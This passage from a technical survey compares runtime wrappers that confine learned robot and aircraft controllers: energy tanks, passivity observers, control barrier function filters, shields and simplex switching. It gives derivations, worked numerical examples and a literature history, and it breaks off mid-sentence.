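# Energy-Based Wrappers, Barrier-Function Filters, Shields and Simplex Switching: Four Ways to Confine a Learned Controller at Runtime

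## What the four wrappers watch and what they change

A runtime wrapper is a small layer of software between a controller and the machine it drives. It can change or replace the controller's commands before they reach the motors. Engineers use wrappers when they cannot prove how the controller itself will behave. A learned controller is the obvious example, since it is usually a neural network and training provides no such proof. Aerospace engineers call the practice run time assurance, while others call it safety filtering, sandboxing or active safety.

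Energy-based wrappers limit how much energy a controller can put into the machine. Barrier-function filters, shields and simplex switches keep the machine out of forbidden states, such as a collision. Neither guarantee implies the other. A robot arm limited to a few joules can still drift slowly into a forbidden region, and an arm that stays inside its permitted region can still hit something forcefully there. Califano (2023), in *Passivity-Preserving Safety-Critical Control using Control Barrier Functions*, warns that "safety" in the barrier-function literature does not in general mean protection from hazards such as a robot striking a person, which engineers often express as limits on energy or power. He also warns that passivity, the property that energy wrappers enforce, does not imply physical safety. The two families overlap a little, since "kinetic energy below five joules" describes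 a set of states and a barrier filter can enforce it.

### The loop, and why engineers verify the wrapper

The plant is the physical system under control, such as a robot arm or an aircraft. Sensors measure its state: the list of numbers, typically positions and velocities, that together with the commands still to come determines how the plant will move. The learned controller takes in the state and issues a command, such as a set of joint torques. This is the nominal command. Without a wrapper it would go straight to the actuators. With one, the loop runs like this, many times a second:

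plant → measured state → learned controller → nominal command → wrapper → actual command → plant

The wrapper reads the sensors directly, so it does not depend on the controller for information about the plant's state. The tutorial *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) treats the wrapper as a function that takes a state and a nominal command and returns the actual command. The actual command must first keep the state within its constraints and, subject to that, stay as close as possible to the nominal command. An energy wrapper also needs some memory, because the energy left in a budget depends on everything the controller has done so far.

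Commercial aviation defines an "extremely improbable" failure as one with a probability of one in a billion, and no practical amount of test flying could establish that figure for a neural network. A proof could, but Hobbs and colleagues note that these networks are often too complex for rigorous guarantees. If a wrapper's guarantee holds for every possible nominal command, the proof doesn't need to consider the network. Verification then gets no harder as the controller grows more complex, and engineers don't need to repeat it after the network is retrained.

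*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with a sorting example. Suppose programmers have a slow program, Bubble Sort, that they have proved correct, and a fast one that they cannot verify. They run the fast one, but it can access the list only through a small verified module that can reorder items but not add, delete or alter them. The module then checks in a single pass that the list is in order. If the check fails, or the fast program overruns its timer, Bubble Sort sorts the list instead, so the answer is always right whatever the fast program does.

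Machines are harder to check than lists, because nobody can check in general whether a steering command is "correct". Sha instead checks the state that the command would lead to. If a simple, trusted controller could still recover from that state, the system can execute the command, even if it is a poor one.

With these wrappers, engineers must show that the wrapper's code, sensors and model of the plant are correct, instead of proving that the learned controller is safe. A guarantee derived from the model no longer holds if the real plant differs too much from it. A wrapper also does nothing to complete the task. For example, one that always held a car's brakes on would keep the car safe on level ground but prevent it from going anywhere.

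### Wrappers that count energy

A power port is a pair of variables whose product is the power passing between two systems. Force and velocity are one such pair, as are torque and angular velocity. Someone who pushes a trolley with 10 newtons of force while it rolls forward at half a metre per second delivers 5 watts to it. If the trolley rolls back against the push, the product is negative and power flows from the trolley to the person. A robot's important ports include one at its motors, where the controller acts, and one wherever it touches the outside world.

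A storage function is a non-negative function of the state that plays the part of stored energy. For a mechanical system the natural choice is kinetic plus potential energy. The system is passive if its stored energy never rises by more than the energy supplied through the port:

$$V(x(t)) - V(x(0)) \le \int_0^t y(s)^{\top} u(s)\, ds$$

Here $V$ is the storage function, $x$ the state, and $u$ and $y$ the two variables of the port. Friction accounts for any gap between the two sides of the inequality. An unpowered machine satisfies it by conservation of energy. A machine with a motor and a controller may not, since the motor can draw energy from a battery or the mains and send it out through the port where the robot touches the world. Engineers want passivity at that port because a passive robot and any passive object it touches form a stable system.

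An energy-based wrapper can use an energy tank, which is a counter that holds an energy budget. At each step the wrapper multiplies the torque by the distance the joint has moved to get the work the controller has done, then subtracts it from the budget. Zanella, Palli and colleagues (2023), in *Learning passive policies with virtual energy tanks in robotics*, point out that this figure is exact as long as the torque stays constant during the step and the position sensor is at the motor. When the motor absorbs energy from the arm, the counter goes back up. While the budget is above a small threshold, the wrapper passes the nominal command through unchanged. At the threshold, it cuts the command to zero or, in some designs, limits it.

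An energy tank changes nothing until it is nearly empty, so its effect depends mostly on the starting budget. With a large enough budget, the system can do almost anything and still be formally passive. Zanella and colleagues say the tank then amounts to a trick for proving passivity on paper.

The passivity observer and passivity controller track energy in a similar way but respond differently. They come from haptics, which uses motorised handles to let a user feel virtual objects. The observer adds up force times velocity at the port, sample by sample. A negative total means the system has given out more energy than it took in. The controller then acts as a damper, adding a force proportional to velocity and just strong enough to absorb the excess.

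Hannaford, Ryu and colleagues (2002) tested this in *Testing Time Domain Passivity Control of Haptic Enabled Systems*, where a user pushed a handle into a very stiff virtual block at about 200 millimetres per second. Without the damper, the handle oscillated unstably against the block. With it, contact settled after about 13 bounces. The damper did nothing for the first eight because the earliest contact had dissipated energy, leaving a credit in the count that later bounces had to use up. Resetting the count to zero during free motion made the damper act about 200 milliseconds sooner, and contact settled after about eight bounces. An energy tank has the same weakness, since credit from a calm period remains available during a violent one.

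### Wrappers that track the state

The other three wrappers measure where the plant is in relation to a safe set, the set of states that the wrapper must keep it inside. This set is usually smaller than the set of states that break no rule. Take a car heading for a wall, where the rule is simply not to touch the wall. If the brakes can slow the car by at most $a$ and the wall is a distance $d$ away, the car can stop in time only if its speed $v$ satisfies

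$$v \le \sqrt{2ad}$$

A car that can brake at 5 metres per second squared and is 10 metres from a wall can stop in time only if it is going no faster than 10 metres per second. At 12 metres per second it has broken no rule yet, but it needs 14.4 metres to stop and will hit the wall, so the safe set has to exclude such states.

A set is forward invariant if a system that starts inside it stays inside it for all later time. This depends on the plant and its controller as well as the set. In the example, the states below the speed limit form an invariant set under full braking but not under full throttle. A state-based wrapper has to make the safe set invariant whatever the learned controller commands.

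A control barrier function (CBF) is a function of the state that is non-negative on the safe set. From any state in that set, some available command can always limit how fast the function falls enough to keep the state there. For the car, $2ad - v^2$ is one such function. At every control step, a CBF filter measures the state and uses the plant's equations of motion to calculate how fast the function would fall under each available command. The filter allows a fast fall deep inside the safe set and none at its edge. Among the commands that stay within this limit, it applies the one closest to the nominal command. Far from the wall, the nominal command passes unchanged. As the car gets closer, the filter reduces the throttle and then gradually applies the brakes.

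Designers of a shield do most of the work before the plant runs. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017), they write the safety rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. The rule can therefore cover order and timing, for instance by requiring that a valve, once open, stays open for at least three seconds. They also supply a coarse, finite-state model of the plant's surroundings. An algorithm treats the rule and the model as a game between the controller and its environment, and finds every state from which the controller can avoid a violation forever, however the environment behaves within the model. At runtime the shield either gives the controller a list of safe actions or checks the action it has chosen and replaces it if it is unsafe. The shield intervenes before a violation becomes unavoidable, so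 it would slow a car heading for a cliff while the car still has room to stop. It can be used during training as well as afterwards.

A simplex architecture adds a simple, trusted backup controller, which need not perform the task well. In the F-16 fighter's ground-collision system, the backup rolls the aircraft to wings level, then pulls up at 5 g. A monitor checks whether the backup could still recover if the plant carried on under the main controller. If it could, the main controller's command passes unchanged; otherwise, the backup takes over completely. Designers can compute the recoverable region in advance or have the wrapper simulate the backup's path at each step. They must also decide whether to return control as soon as the monitor's check passes again or wait for a separate release condition. An all-or-nothing switch can flip rapidly back and forth at the boundary of the recoverable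 region, which engineers call chatter.

### Origins

Engineers designed most of these wrappers without neural networks in mind. Crenshaw (2008) traces simplex to Lui Sha's 2001 article "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity", but the architecture is older. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) already calls it Simplex and presents it as a way to upgrade factory and defence software without shutting anything down. In the demonstration, a personal computer balanced an inverted pendulum while audience members rewrote the control software and added any bugs they liked. The new code could improve control of the pendulum but not degrade it.

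Hannaford and Ryu introduced the passivity observer and controller at a conference in 2001 and in a journal article in February 2002. The energy tank is harder to date. Duindam and Stramigioli (2004), in *Port-Based Asymptotic Curve Tracking for Mechanical Systems*, showed how a controller can shift kinetic energy from unwanted directions of motion into the wanted one without creating any. They contrasted their method, which stored no energy, with an earlier scheme that stored it in a virtual flywheel. Califano, Rashad and colleagues (2022), in *On the use of energy tanks for robotic systems*, distinguish the tank from the routing of energy between systems and credit the tank to a separate, later work.

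Barrier functions began as a tool for verifying nonlinear systems, and Aaron Ames and colleagues began turning them into control filters in 2014. Roderick Bloem and colleagues proposed shields for enforcing safety properties at runtime, and Alshiekh's group later adapted them to reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and error from a reward. The Alshiekh paper circulated in 2017, and *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) cites the published version as 2018.

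### Four questions for comparing them

The wrappers come from separate fields, so their proofs use different terms and their experiments measure different things. Four questions still apply to all of them.

- What does the wrapper guarantee? A bound on energy and a bound on position are both theorems, but they rule out different accidents, and each rests on its own assumptions.
- What model does it need? An energy tank needs the force and velocity at a port and no description of the world beyond it. A CBF filter needs equations of motion, and a shield needs a finite model that leaves out nothing dangerous. A simplex switch needs either a recoverable region or a simulation good enough to trust.
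- Does the guarantee survive when wrapped systems are connected? Designers usually prove it for one plant. In use, that plant may share a load with a second robot or follow a vehicle that has a wrapper of its own.
- How does the wrapper intervene? It may cut a command, damp the motion, adjust the command slightly, replace a single action or hand over control entirely. Hobbs and colleagues list some costs of abrupt intervention: worn actuators, interruptions to onboard equipment and an unpleasant ride for passengers.

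## What is proved about energy budgets

An energy tank keeps a robot passive at the point where it touches its environment, whatever torques its controller commands. The proof consists mostly of accounting for the energy that enters and leaves the tank. The guarantee does not limit how fast the energy comes out, and the designer has to choose the size of the budget.

### Deriving the tank

Zanella and colleagues start from the standard equation of motion for a robot arm:

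$$M\ddot q = \tau - (C + D)\,\dot q - \nabla U$$

Here $q$ lists the joint angles, $M$ is the inertia, $C$ collects the centrifugal and Coriolis effects, $D$ is friction, $U$ is potential energy, mostly from gravity, and $\nabla U$ is its gradient with respect to $q$. The torque $\tau$ combines the motor torque $\tau_c$ with the torque from contact. $F$ is the force the outside world exerts on the robot's hand during contact, and $\dot x$ is the hand's velocity.

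The arm's mechanical energy is $E = \tfrac12 \dot q^\top M \dot q + U$. Differentiating it and substituting the equation of motion gives the power balance. The Coriolis terms drop out because they do no net work.

$$\dot E = \dot q^\top \tau_c + \dot x^\top F - \dot q^\top D \dot q$$

The three terms are the power from the motors, the power from the surroundings and the power lost to friction. Passivity at the contact port requires $\dot E \le \dot x^\top F$. Friction helps satisfy this inequality, but the motor term can be positive, which works against it.

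The tank is a fictitious energy store with a single state $z$ and energy $T = \tfrac12 z^2$. If $w$ is the nominal torque, the wrapper links the tank to the arm as follows:

$$\tau_c = \frac{w}{z}\,z = w, \qquad \dot z = -\frac{w^\top \dot q}{z}$$

The first equation delivers exactly the torque that the controller wanted. The second makes the tank's energy change at the rate $\dot T = z\dot z = -w^\top \dot q$, so the tank loses whatever the arm gains through its motors. Engineers call such a link power-preserving. Adding the two stores together gives

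$$\dot E + \dot T = w^\top \dot q + \dot x^\top F - \dot q^\top D \dot q - w^\top \dot q \le \dot x^\top F$$

The controller's contribution cancels for every $w$, so the result holds for a neural network as well as for a spring and damper. If $U$ is zero at its minimum, neither $E$ nor $T$ can fall below zero. Integrating over time then shows that the surroundings can never extract more net energy than $E(0) + T(0)$, the energy in the arm and the tank at the start.

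The link fails when $z$ reaches zero, because it divides by $z$. The wrapper therefore checks the level and applies

$$\bar w = \begin{cases} w & \text{if } T > \varepsilon \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

for some small threshold $\varepsilon$. Once the command is zero, both of the terms that cancelled are zero too, and the inequality still holds. Califano and colleagues add an exception that lets a command through below the threshold if it would put energy back.

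In another worked example, a controller pushes a 1-kilogram mass from rest with a constant force of 1 newton, using a tank that holds 1 joule. The tank's level falls as $1 - t^2/2$ and reaches zero after 1.41 seconds, when the mass has travelled 1 metre and is moving at 1.41 metres per second. Writing the tank's energy as $e^z$, as some designers had done to avoid the cut-off, does not prevent the tank from emptying at the same moment. Although $e^z$ is positive for every finite $z$, $z$ goes to minus infinity at 1.41 seconds. Every tank that supplies the energy for a controller's commands needs a rule for what happens when it runs out.

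In a model without gravity, an arm moving freely can never have more kinetic energy than it started with plus the usable energy in the tank, so the same sum also caps its speed. *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) applies this limit to a technical specification for robots that work beside people.

### Counting energy in a sampled controller

A real controller is a computer program that updates its commands at intervals. Between updates the motor holds the last torque, $w_k$. The work done during step $k$, which lasts for a time $h$, is then

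$$\int_{kh}^{(k+1)h} w_k^\top \dot q \, dt = w_k^\top (q_{k+1} - q_k)$$

The constant torque comes outside the integral, and the integral of velocity is the change in position. The step length $h$ does not appear in the result, so the energy count is exact even if the controller runs slowly. Folkertsma and Stramigioli (2017), in *Energy in Robotics*, simulated a motor lifting a 1-kilogram mass by half a metre, with the controller running at 50, 10 and 5 updates a second. The lifting got worse at the lower rates, but the energy count matched the true figure at all three.

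However, the torque must actually be constant between counts. Many learned controllers issue a target velocity or position, which a faster inner loop turns into torque. The wrapper then has to count at the inner loop's rate.

Position sensors also have limited resolution. Folkertsma and Stramigioli bound the resulting energy error in each step by the torque times one sensor increment, and show that the total uncertainty grows with time. For a motor producing 0.1 newton-metres, with 4,096 increments per turn and 1,000 samples per second, the gap between the upper and lower bounds widens by about 0.15 joules every second. The true error would grow that fast only if the joint jittered in the worst possible way at every step.

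Zanella and colleagues build a sampled tank on this count. If $e_k$ is the level at step $k$, their update rule is

$$e_{k+1} = e_k - \max\{0,\; w_k^\top (q_{k+1} - q_k)\}$$

The $\max$ means that the tank never refills. When the motor absorbs energy from the arm, the wrapper writes that energy off. Their theorem is that, with torque constant over each step,

$$(E_{k+1} + e_{k+1}) - (E_k + e_k) \le \int_{kh}^{(k+1)h} \dot x^\top F \, dt$$

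The proof integrates the power balance over one step. The arm's energy changes by the motor work plus the energy from the surroundings, minus friction losses. The tank's level falls by at least the motor work, so adding the two changes cancels the motor work or leaves a negative remainder. Friction losses are never negative, so the sum of the two changes is at most the energy from the surroundings.

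The count is exact at any step length, but the cut-off can be late because the wrapper checks the level only at the start of each step and then holds the torque until the next. A joint exerting 50 newton-metres at 2 radians per second does 2 joules of work in a fiftieth of a second, and the level can fall below zero by nearly that much. The energy that the surroundings can extract stays bounded, but the bound rises by one step's work unless the threshold $\varepsilon$ is large enough to cover it.

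### Damping after the energy appears

Hannaford and Ryu's passivity observer also keeps a running total, but it starts from zero and treats a negative balance as a fault to repair. With $f_n$ and $v_n$ for the force and velocity at the port in step $n$, the total is

$$W_n = W_{n-1} + h\,(f_n v_n + \alpha_{n-1} v_{n-1}^2)$$

where the last term credits the energy that the damper absorbed in the previous step. A damper of strength $\alpha$ moving at velocity $v$ absorbs $\alpha v^2 h$ joules per step. Setting that equal to the deficit gives the strength that the passivity controller needs:

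$$\alpha_n = \begin{cases} -\,W_n / (h\, v_n^2) & \text{if } W_n < 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The controller then adds $\alpha_n v_n$ to the force at the port. If the motor can produce that force, the deficit is gone within one step.

The actuator often cannot supply the force needed to clear an energy deficit in one time step. That force equals the deficit divided by $h v_n$, the step length times the velocity, so it grows as the motion slows. Clearing a deficit of 2 millijoules in a one-millisecond step takes 20 newtons at 10 centimetres per second and 200 newtons at 1 centimetre per second. Groothuis, Folkertsma and Stramigioli (2018), in *A General Approach to Achieving Stability and Safe Behavior*, report that actuator saturation can make passivity difficult or impossible to achieve by this method, and that the published experiments needed precise measurements of the interaction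 force. Sampled force times sampled velocity only approximates the energy exchanged, unlike the position-based count above.

The tank and the observer therefore suit different jobs. A tank lets the controller inject energy up to a preset limit. The observer lets it put out only as much energy as the port has already taken in. This restriction suits a virtual wall, which should not supply energy, better than a robot that has to lift something.

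### Why passivity, and not something weaker

The argument for requiring a robot to be passive, and not just stable in the situations it is likely to meet, is that nobody can list those situations and that under any weaker requirement the robot could be unstable in some situation.

Folkertsma and Stramigioli prove that every non-passive system can be destabilised by some passive partner. If a robot is not passive, some pattern of motion at its contact port extracts unlimited energy from it. The partner is a single energy store with an adjustable link, programmed to reproduce that pattern. The link neither creates nor destroys energy, so the partner is passive, and the energy the robot gives out accumulates in the store without bound. The proof uses the same mathematics as the energy tank, but with the tank in the environment and the robot filling it.

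The partner in this proof is constructed for the purpose, and Folkertsma and Stramigioli accept that a robot may never encounter it. Simpler partners can have the same effect. *The converse of the passivity and small-gain theorems for input-output maps* (Khong and van der Schaft, 2017) gives the example of a mass with damping $d$ that touches a spring. The spring loses energy internally at a rate set by $s$, which is zero for a perfect spring. For a mass $m$, the pair is stable only if $d/m + s > 0$. Suppose a controller gives a 1-kilogram mass slightly negative damping, $d = -0.1$. The pair settles if the spring has $s = 0.5$, and an engineer who tested only that spring would approve the controller, but the oscillation grows if the spring is perfect. To be stable with every spring, the mass needs $d > 0$.

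Khong and van der Schaft also prove a stricter general result, in which stability means that the response never exceeds a fixed multiple of the disturbance. A system must be output strictly passive to be stable in this sense with every passive partner. For a robot, this means losing energy at a rate at least proportional to its velocity squared. Colgate and Hogan proved a version in 1988 for linear systems with one input and one output. *Converse Theorems for Integral Quadratic Constraints* (2019) gives a variant in which plain passivity is necessary and sufficient, provided the partner dissipates some energy.

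These stricter theorems do not clearly apply to a robot run by a neural network. *Converse passivity theorems* (Khong and van der Schaft, 2017) stated the result for any bounded system whose behaviour does not change with time, including nonlinear ones. The later paper narrows it to a class of linear systems. Its central lemma requires a set of signals that contains the sum of any two of its members, and the signals of a nonlinear system do not generally form such a set. For nonlinear robots, the argument relies on the made-to-order partner. Khong and van der Schaft interpret an earlier form of that argument as showing only that, for any chosen amount of energy, some passive partner can extract more.

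Califano and colleagues point out that much of the control community does not regard passivity as necessary, and that it has nothing to do with how well a robot performs its task. Walking, for instance, needs a continual supply of energy, so a strictly passive design cannot do it. The theorems also assume a passive environment, but a person can add energy by pushing back. Groothuis and colleagues say that a robot with an active partner must also dissipate enough energy to absorb what the partner generates. The necessity argument is strongest for a robot that will touch unknown but inert objects.

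### What the wrapper has to know

The update rule contains none of the inertia, friction and gravity terms that appear in the derivation. To run the tank, the wrapper needs only the torque each motor applies and the position of each joint. It needs no model of the arm, the network or whatever the arm touches.

The guarantee depends on accurate measurements. Engineers usually infer torque from motor current, and a motor that produces 5 per cent more torque than its current implies will do 5 per cent more work than the tank records. If a central computer keeps the count and its link to a joint fails, the motor may keep applying its last torque while the count stops changing. Groothuis and colleagues therefore give each actuator its own budget and enforce it next to the motor, so that the guarantee does not depend on communication.

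### Large budgets, refilling and dropped loads

The proof does not restrict $T(0)$. A robot hand with an effective mass of 5 kilograms can reach 1.4 metres per second on a budget of 5 joules and 6.3 metres per second on 100 joules. Both budgets satisfy the theorem, which allows the controller to use all of the energy in a single impact.

Refilling can turn a small energy budget into a large one. Suppose a robot with 3 joules in its tank slowly lowers a 10-kilogram load by a metre. Its motors absorb about 98 joules on the way down, and if that energy refills the tank, the tank then holds about 101. The controller can use all of it for a sudden movement. This is consistent with the theorems, because $E(0)$ included the load's potential energy. But the tank's initial level, which the designer sets, is a poor guide to how much energy the controller will later have available.

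Some designers cap the tank with an overflow valve that discards energy above a maximum. Zanella's group forbids refilling, so a robot that raises and lowers the same load all day draws energy from the tank for every lift and never puts any back. Other designs refill the tank from energy lost to damping. *Energy Tank-Based Policies for Robust Aerial Physical Interaction with Moving Objects* (Brunner, Giacomini and colleagues, 2022) does this on a flying robot, but returns only 40 per cent of the dissipated power to keep a margin.

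If the wrapper cuts the torque to zero when the tank is empty, an arm that is holding something up will fall. The system is still passive, because a falling load only converts potential energy into kinetic energy, but a load that falls a metre lands at 4.4 metres per second.

Several designs replace the plain cut with a gentler response. *An Optimization Approach for a Robust and Flexible Control in Collaborative Applications* (2021) looks for the behaviour closest to the desired one that the remaining energy allows. As the energy level approaches its minimum, Brunner and colleagues smoothly fade out only the parts of the command that could break passivity. They keep the part that cancels gravity, so their aerial vehicle does not fall.

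In *Passivity-Centric Safe Reinforcement Learning for Contact-Rich Robotic Tasks* (Zhang, Solak and colleagues, 2025), the learned controller chooses small movements and a stiffness, and a conventional spring-and-damper controller turns them into torques. When the energy tank is empty, the wrapper holds the stiffness at its last value, and the arm continues to operate as an ordinary spring-and-damper system.

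These remedies give up some of the tank's generality. Cancelling gravity requires a model of the robot's weight, and an arm that has picked up an unexpected load will still sag. Freezing the stiffness works only for controllers that have one. If a network outputs raw torques and has no model, the only fallback covered by the basic theorem is zero torque.

### Choosing the budget

The obvious way to avoid an oversized budget is to find out how much energy the task needs. The task energy is the lowest starting level that lets the robot finish the task without emptying the tank. It depends on the tank's rules as well as the task, since a tank that accepts returned energy can start lower.

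Zanella and colleagues estimate the energy a task needs by running the trained controller many times with the cut-off disabled and taking the most energy spent in any run. They then start the tank slightly above that figure. If the robot runs out, it has probably met something absent from the earlier runs, so the cut-off also serves as an alarm.

The estimate is statistical, unlike the theorem. After 100 runs under the same conditions, the chance that the next run needs more energy than any so far is about 1 per cent, before any added margin. A robot that repeats its task a thousand times a day would stop unnecessarily several times a day unless the margin were generous. A poor estimate can interrupt work or loosen the bound on the energy, but the theorem still guarantees passivity. Califano and colleagues doubt that the approach extends to complicated tasks, where someone must decide case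 by case when to add energy and how much to add.

Even a well-chosen budget can do harm if the robot spends it all at once. Shahriari, Johannsmeier and Haddadin (2018), in *Valve-based Virtual Energy Tanks*, introduced valves that limit the flow of power out of the tank. In the simplest version, if the nominal command would draw power $P$ and the limit is $P_{\max}$, the wrapper multiplies the command by

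$$\alpha = \min\left\{1,\; \frac{P_{\max}}{P}\right\}$$

whenever $P$ is positive. With a limit of 10 watts, a 5-joule budget lasts at least half a second.

Brunner and colleagues tested such a limit by having their flying robot push a cart of unknown mass over a small obstacle, with a target force of 16 newtons. With the force-tracking power limited to 1.5 watts, the robot pushed the cart over the obstacle and continued at a controlled speed. Without the limits, it accelerated so quickly once past the obstacle that it became unstable and the team had to stop the test. With the limits, the valves tended to switch rapidly between high and low settings, and the filter that fixed this made the robot's behavior more conservative than necessary.

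A power limit still does not limit force. A hand moving at 1 centimetre per second can press with 1,000 newtons while delivering only 10 watts, and a stationary hand can press as hard as its motors allow while delivering no mechanical power. Preventing a robot from crushing something requires a separate limit on force, and Zhang's group trains its controllers with one.

### Does passivity itself need a flow limit?

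Zhang and colleagues write that, to make a system passive, the wrapper must restrict the flow between controller and robot as well as bound the energy in the tank. They criticise Zanella's tank for lacking such a restriction, and cite *Power Flow Regulation, Adaptation, and Learning for Intrinsically Robust Virtual Energy Tanks* (Shahriari, Johannsmeier and colleagues, 2020).

The derivation shows that passivity limits the total energy that comes out of a port, but not how fast it comes out. The motor term cancels at every instant, whether the flow is 1 watt or 1,000. Brunner and colleagues note that their system is passive for any valve setting, and describe the limits as an additional layer of safety. Michel, Saveriano and Lee (2024), in *A Novel Safety Aware Energy Tank Formulation Based on Control Barrier Functions*, treat sudden releases of energy as a danger that remains after a tank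 has ensured passivity.

The confusion probably began with the 2020 paper by Shahriari's group. They warn in the abstract that a sudden drain of the tank may cause a surge of "potentially problematic, passivity-violating energy somewhere in the system". But they present the flow limit as a way to make the robot robust to unexpected changes, which is different from claiming that the tank's inequality fails without one.

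A flow limit does help the proof when the controller is sampled. The tank can then drain past empty by up to one step's work, and capping the power limits that overshoot to roughly $P_{\max} h$. At 10 watts and a thousand steps a second, that is about a hundredth of a joule. A designer without a flow limit can get the same protection by raising the threshold $\varepsilon$.

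## What is proved about keeping the state in a safe set

Barrier-function filters, shields and simplex switches, unlike energy tanks, need a defined set of allowed states that the plant never has to leave, because some available command can always keep it inside. These three wrappers differ in how designers find the set and in what happens when the state nears its edge.

### One set behind three wrappers

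The constraint set, $\mathcal{C}$, consists of the states in which no rule is currently broken. It includes states from which a violation is already unavoidable, for example when a car is travelling too fast to stop before a wall.

The safe set, $\mathcal{S}$, excludes such states. From every state in it, some sequence of commands within the actuators' limits keeps the plant in $\mathcal{S}$ forever. Control engineers call such a set control invariant. The largest such set inside $\mathcal{C}$ is the viability kernel, and it contains every state from which a violation can still be avoided.

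The tutorial by Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, gives a formula for the kernel. Let $l(x)$ measure how far the state is from breaking a rule, with negative values for states that break one. Then define

$$V(x) = \sup_{u(\cdot)} \; \min_{\tau \ge 0} \; l(x(\tau))$$

The minimum is the safety margin at the worst moment of one possible future, and the supremum is the largest such margin over all choices of commands. If $V(x)$ is negative, no controller can prevent a violation. The states with $V(x) \ge 0$ make up the viability kernel.

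Computing $V$ means solving a differential equation over the whole state space, a method known as Hamilton–Jacobi reachability. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) puts the method's practical limit at fewer than six state variables. Designers of larger systems usually settle for a smaller safe set that they can compute. The guarantee still holds for that set, but the wrapper intervenes earlier than necessary.

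Wang and colleagues describe a safety filter as a monitor, a fallback and a rule for intervening. The proof of safety is the same induction for all three wrappers. Suppose the state is in $\mathcal{S}$ now. If the nominal command would keep it there, the monitor lets the command through. Otherwise, the wrapper substitutes a command that does, which exists because $\mathcal{S}$ is control invariant. Either way, the next state is in $\mathcal{S}$, so the same argument applies at the next step.

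The proof assumes that the plant starts inside $\mathcal{S}$, that the sensors measure the state correctly and that the model predicts the next state correctly.

### The barrier condition

A CBF filter describes the safe set with a function $h$ that is non-negative inside it and negative outside. The usual filter also needs equations of motion that are affine in the command, meaning that the command $u$ enters them only as a linear term:

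$$\dot x = f(x) + g(x)\,u$$

Here $f$ is the plant's motion when the command is zero, and $g$ is the effect of each unit of command. A robot arm has this form when the command is a set of motor torques. The chain rule then gives the rate at which $h$ changes:

$$\dot h(x,u) = \nabla h(x)^\top \big(f(x) + g(x)\,u\big)$$

By a theorem of Mitio Nagumo, if $h$ is smooth and its gradient does not vanish at the edge of $\mathcal{S}$, the set is control invariant exactly when, at every point on the edge, some available command makes $\dot h \ge 0$. Designers can therefore check one inequality at each edge point instead of searching through all possible future trajectories.

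Nagumo's condition makes a poor control rule, however, because it applies only on the edge, and the edge has no thickness. A plant could be racing towards it with nothing to slow it down until the last instant. The barrier condition extends the restriction across the whole set and relaxes it away from the edge. The function $h$ is a control barrier function if

$$\sup_{u \in U} \; \nabla h(x)^\top \big(f(x) + g(x)\,u\big) \ge -\alpha(h(x))$$

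where $U$ is the set of commands that the actuators can carry out, and $\alpha$ is a continuous, strictly increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$. Often $\alpha$ is just a constant multiplied by $h$.

At each control step, the filter solves the following problem for the nominal command $u_{\text{nom}}$:

$$u^*(x) = \arg\min_{u \in U} \|u - u_{\text{nom}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \nabla h^\top (f + g\,u) \ge -\alpha(h)$$

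If the actuator limits are linear in $u$, this is a quadratic program, because it minimises a squared distance under linear constraints. Standard software solves small quadratic programs quickly.

The invariance theorem, in the form Califano gives, is that any locally Lipschitz controller that satisfies the barrier condition makes $\mathcal{S}$ forward invariant. "Locally Lipschitz" means that the command never jumps or changes infinitely steeply as the state changes, so the equations of motion have exactly one solution. The proof is easy to see when $\alpha(h) = kh$ for a constant $k$. The condition is then $\dot h \ge -kh$, and integrating it gives

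$$h(x(t)) \ge h(x(0))\, e^{-kt}$$

The margin can shrink no faster than an exponential, so if it starts positive it never reaches zero.

Definitions differ on where the inequality must hold. *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (2021) requires it only inside the safe set, which is enough for invariance. *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) requires it at every state. The stronger version helps when a disturbance such as a gust pushes the plant outside the set. There, $h$ is negative, so $-\alpha(h)$ is positive and the filter has to drive $h$ back up towards zero.

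### The filter's correction, and an example

When there is a single barrier and the actuators have no limits, the quadratic program has a closed-form solution. Write $b = g^\top \nabla h$ for the direction in command space that raises $h$ fastest, and

$$\Psi = \dot h(x, u_{\text{nom}}) + \alpha(h(x))$$

for the amount by which the nominal command satisfies the barrier condition. As long as $b$ is not zero,

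$$u^* = u_{\text{nom}} + \frac{b}{\|b\|^2}\,\max\{0, -\Psi\}$$

If $\Psi$ is positive or zero, the filter leaves the nominal command unchanged. If $\Psi$ is negative, the filter adds the smallest correction along $b$ that raises $\Psi$ to zero.

Hobbs and colleagues use a spinning spacecraft as one of their examples. In a version with a single axis, the spacecraft has moment of inertia $J$, spins at rate $\omega$ and receives torque $u$. The barrier $h = K - J\omega^2$ caps its kinetic energy at $K/2$. Since $\dot h = -2\omega u$, the barrier condition with $\alpha(h) = h$ is

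$$K - J\omega^2 - 2\omega u \ge 0$$

With $J = 10$ kilogram metres squared and $K = 10$ joules, the spin limit is 1 radian per second. If a faulty controller keeps commanding 5 newton-metres in the direction of spin, the filter allows 1.06 newton-metres at 0.9 radians per second, 0.10 at 0.99, and none at the limit. The barrier is valid even with weak thrusters, because zero torque leaves the energy unchanged.

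Doubling $\alpha$ would allow twice the torque at each of those speeds, so the filter would act later and more sharply. Both values keep the spin below the limit in the model, but the smaller one leaves more room for measurement noise and delay.

### Where barriers come from

According to Hobbs and colleagues, if $\mathcal{S}$ is control invariant, designers can always find an $\alpha$ that makes the barrier condition achievable. The hard part is finding a large invariant set. For simple machines, engineers derive one by hand from a stopping distance or an energy limit. For plants with polynomial equations, sum-of-squares optimisation can search for one automatically, which takes a moderate to large amount of computation.

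Wabersich and colleagues, who work at Bosch, build barriers from sets that designers already know how to compute. Take a linear plant and a convex control-invariant set with the origin in its interior. For each state, find the factor by which the set must grow or shrink about the origin for the state to lie exactly on its edge. One minus that factor is a valid barrier function. A state halfway to the edge, for instance, has $h = 0.5$. The filter works in discrete time, and with a linear $\alpha$ its condition inside the set is

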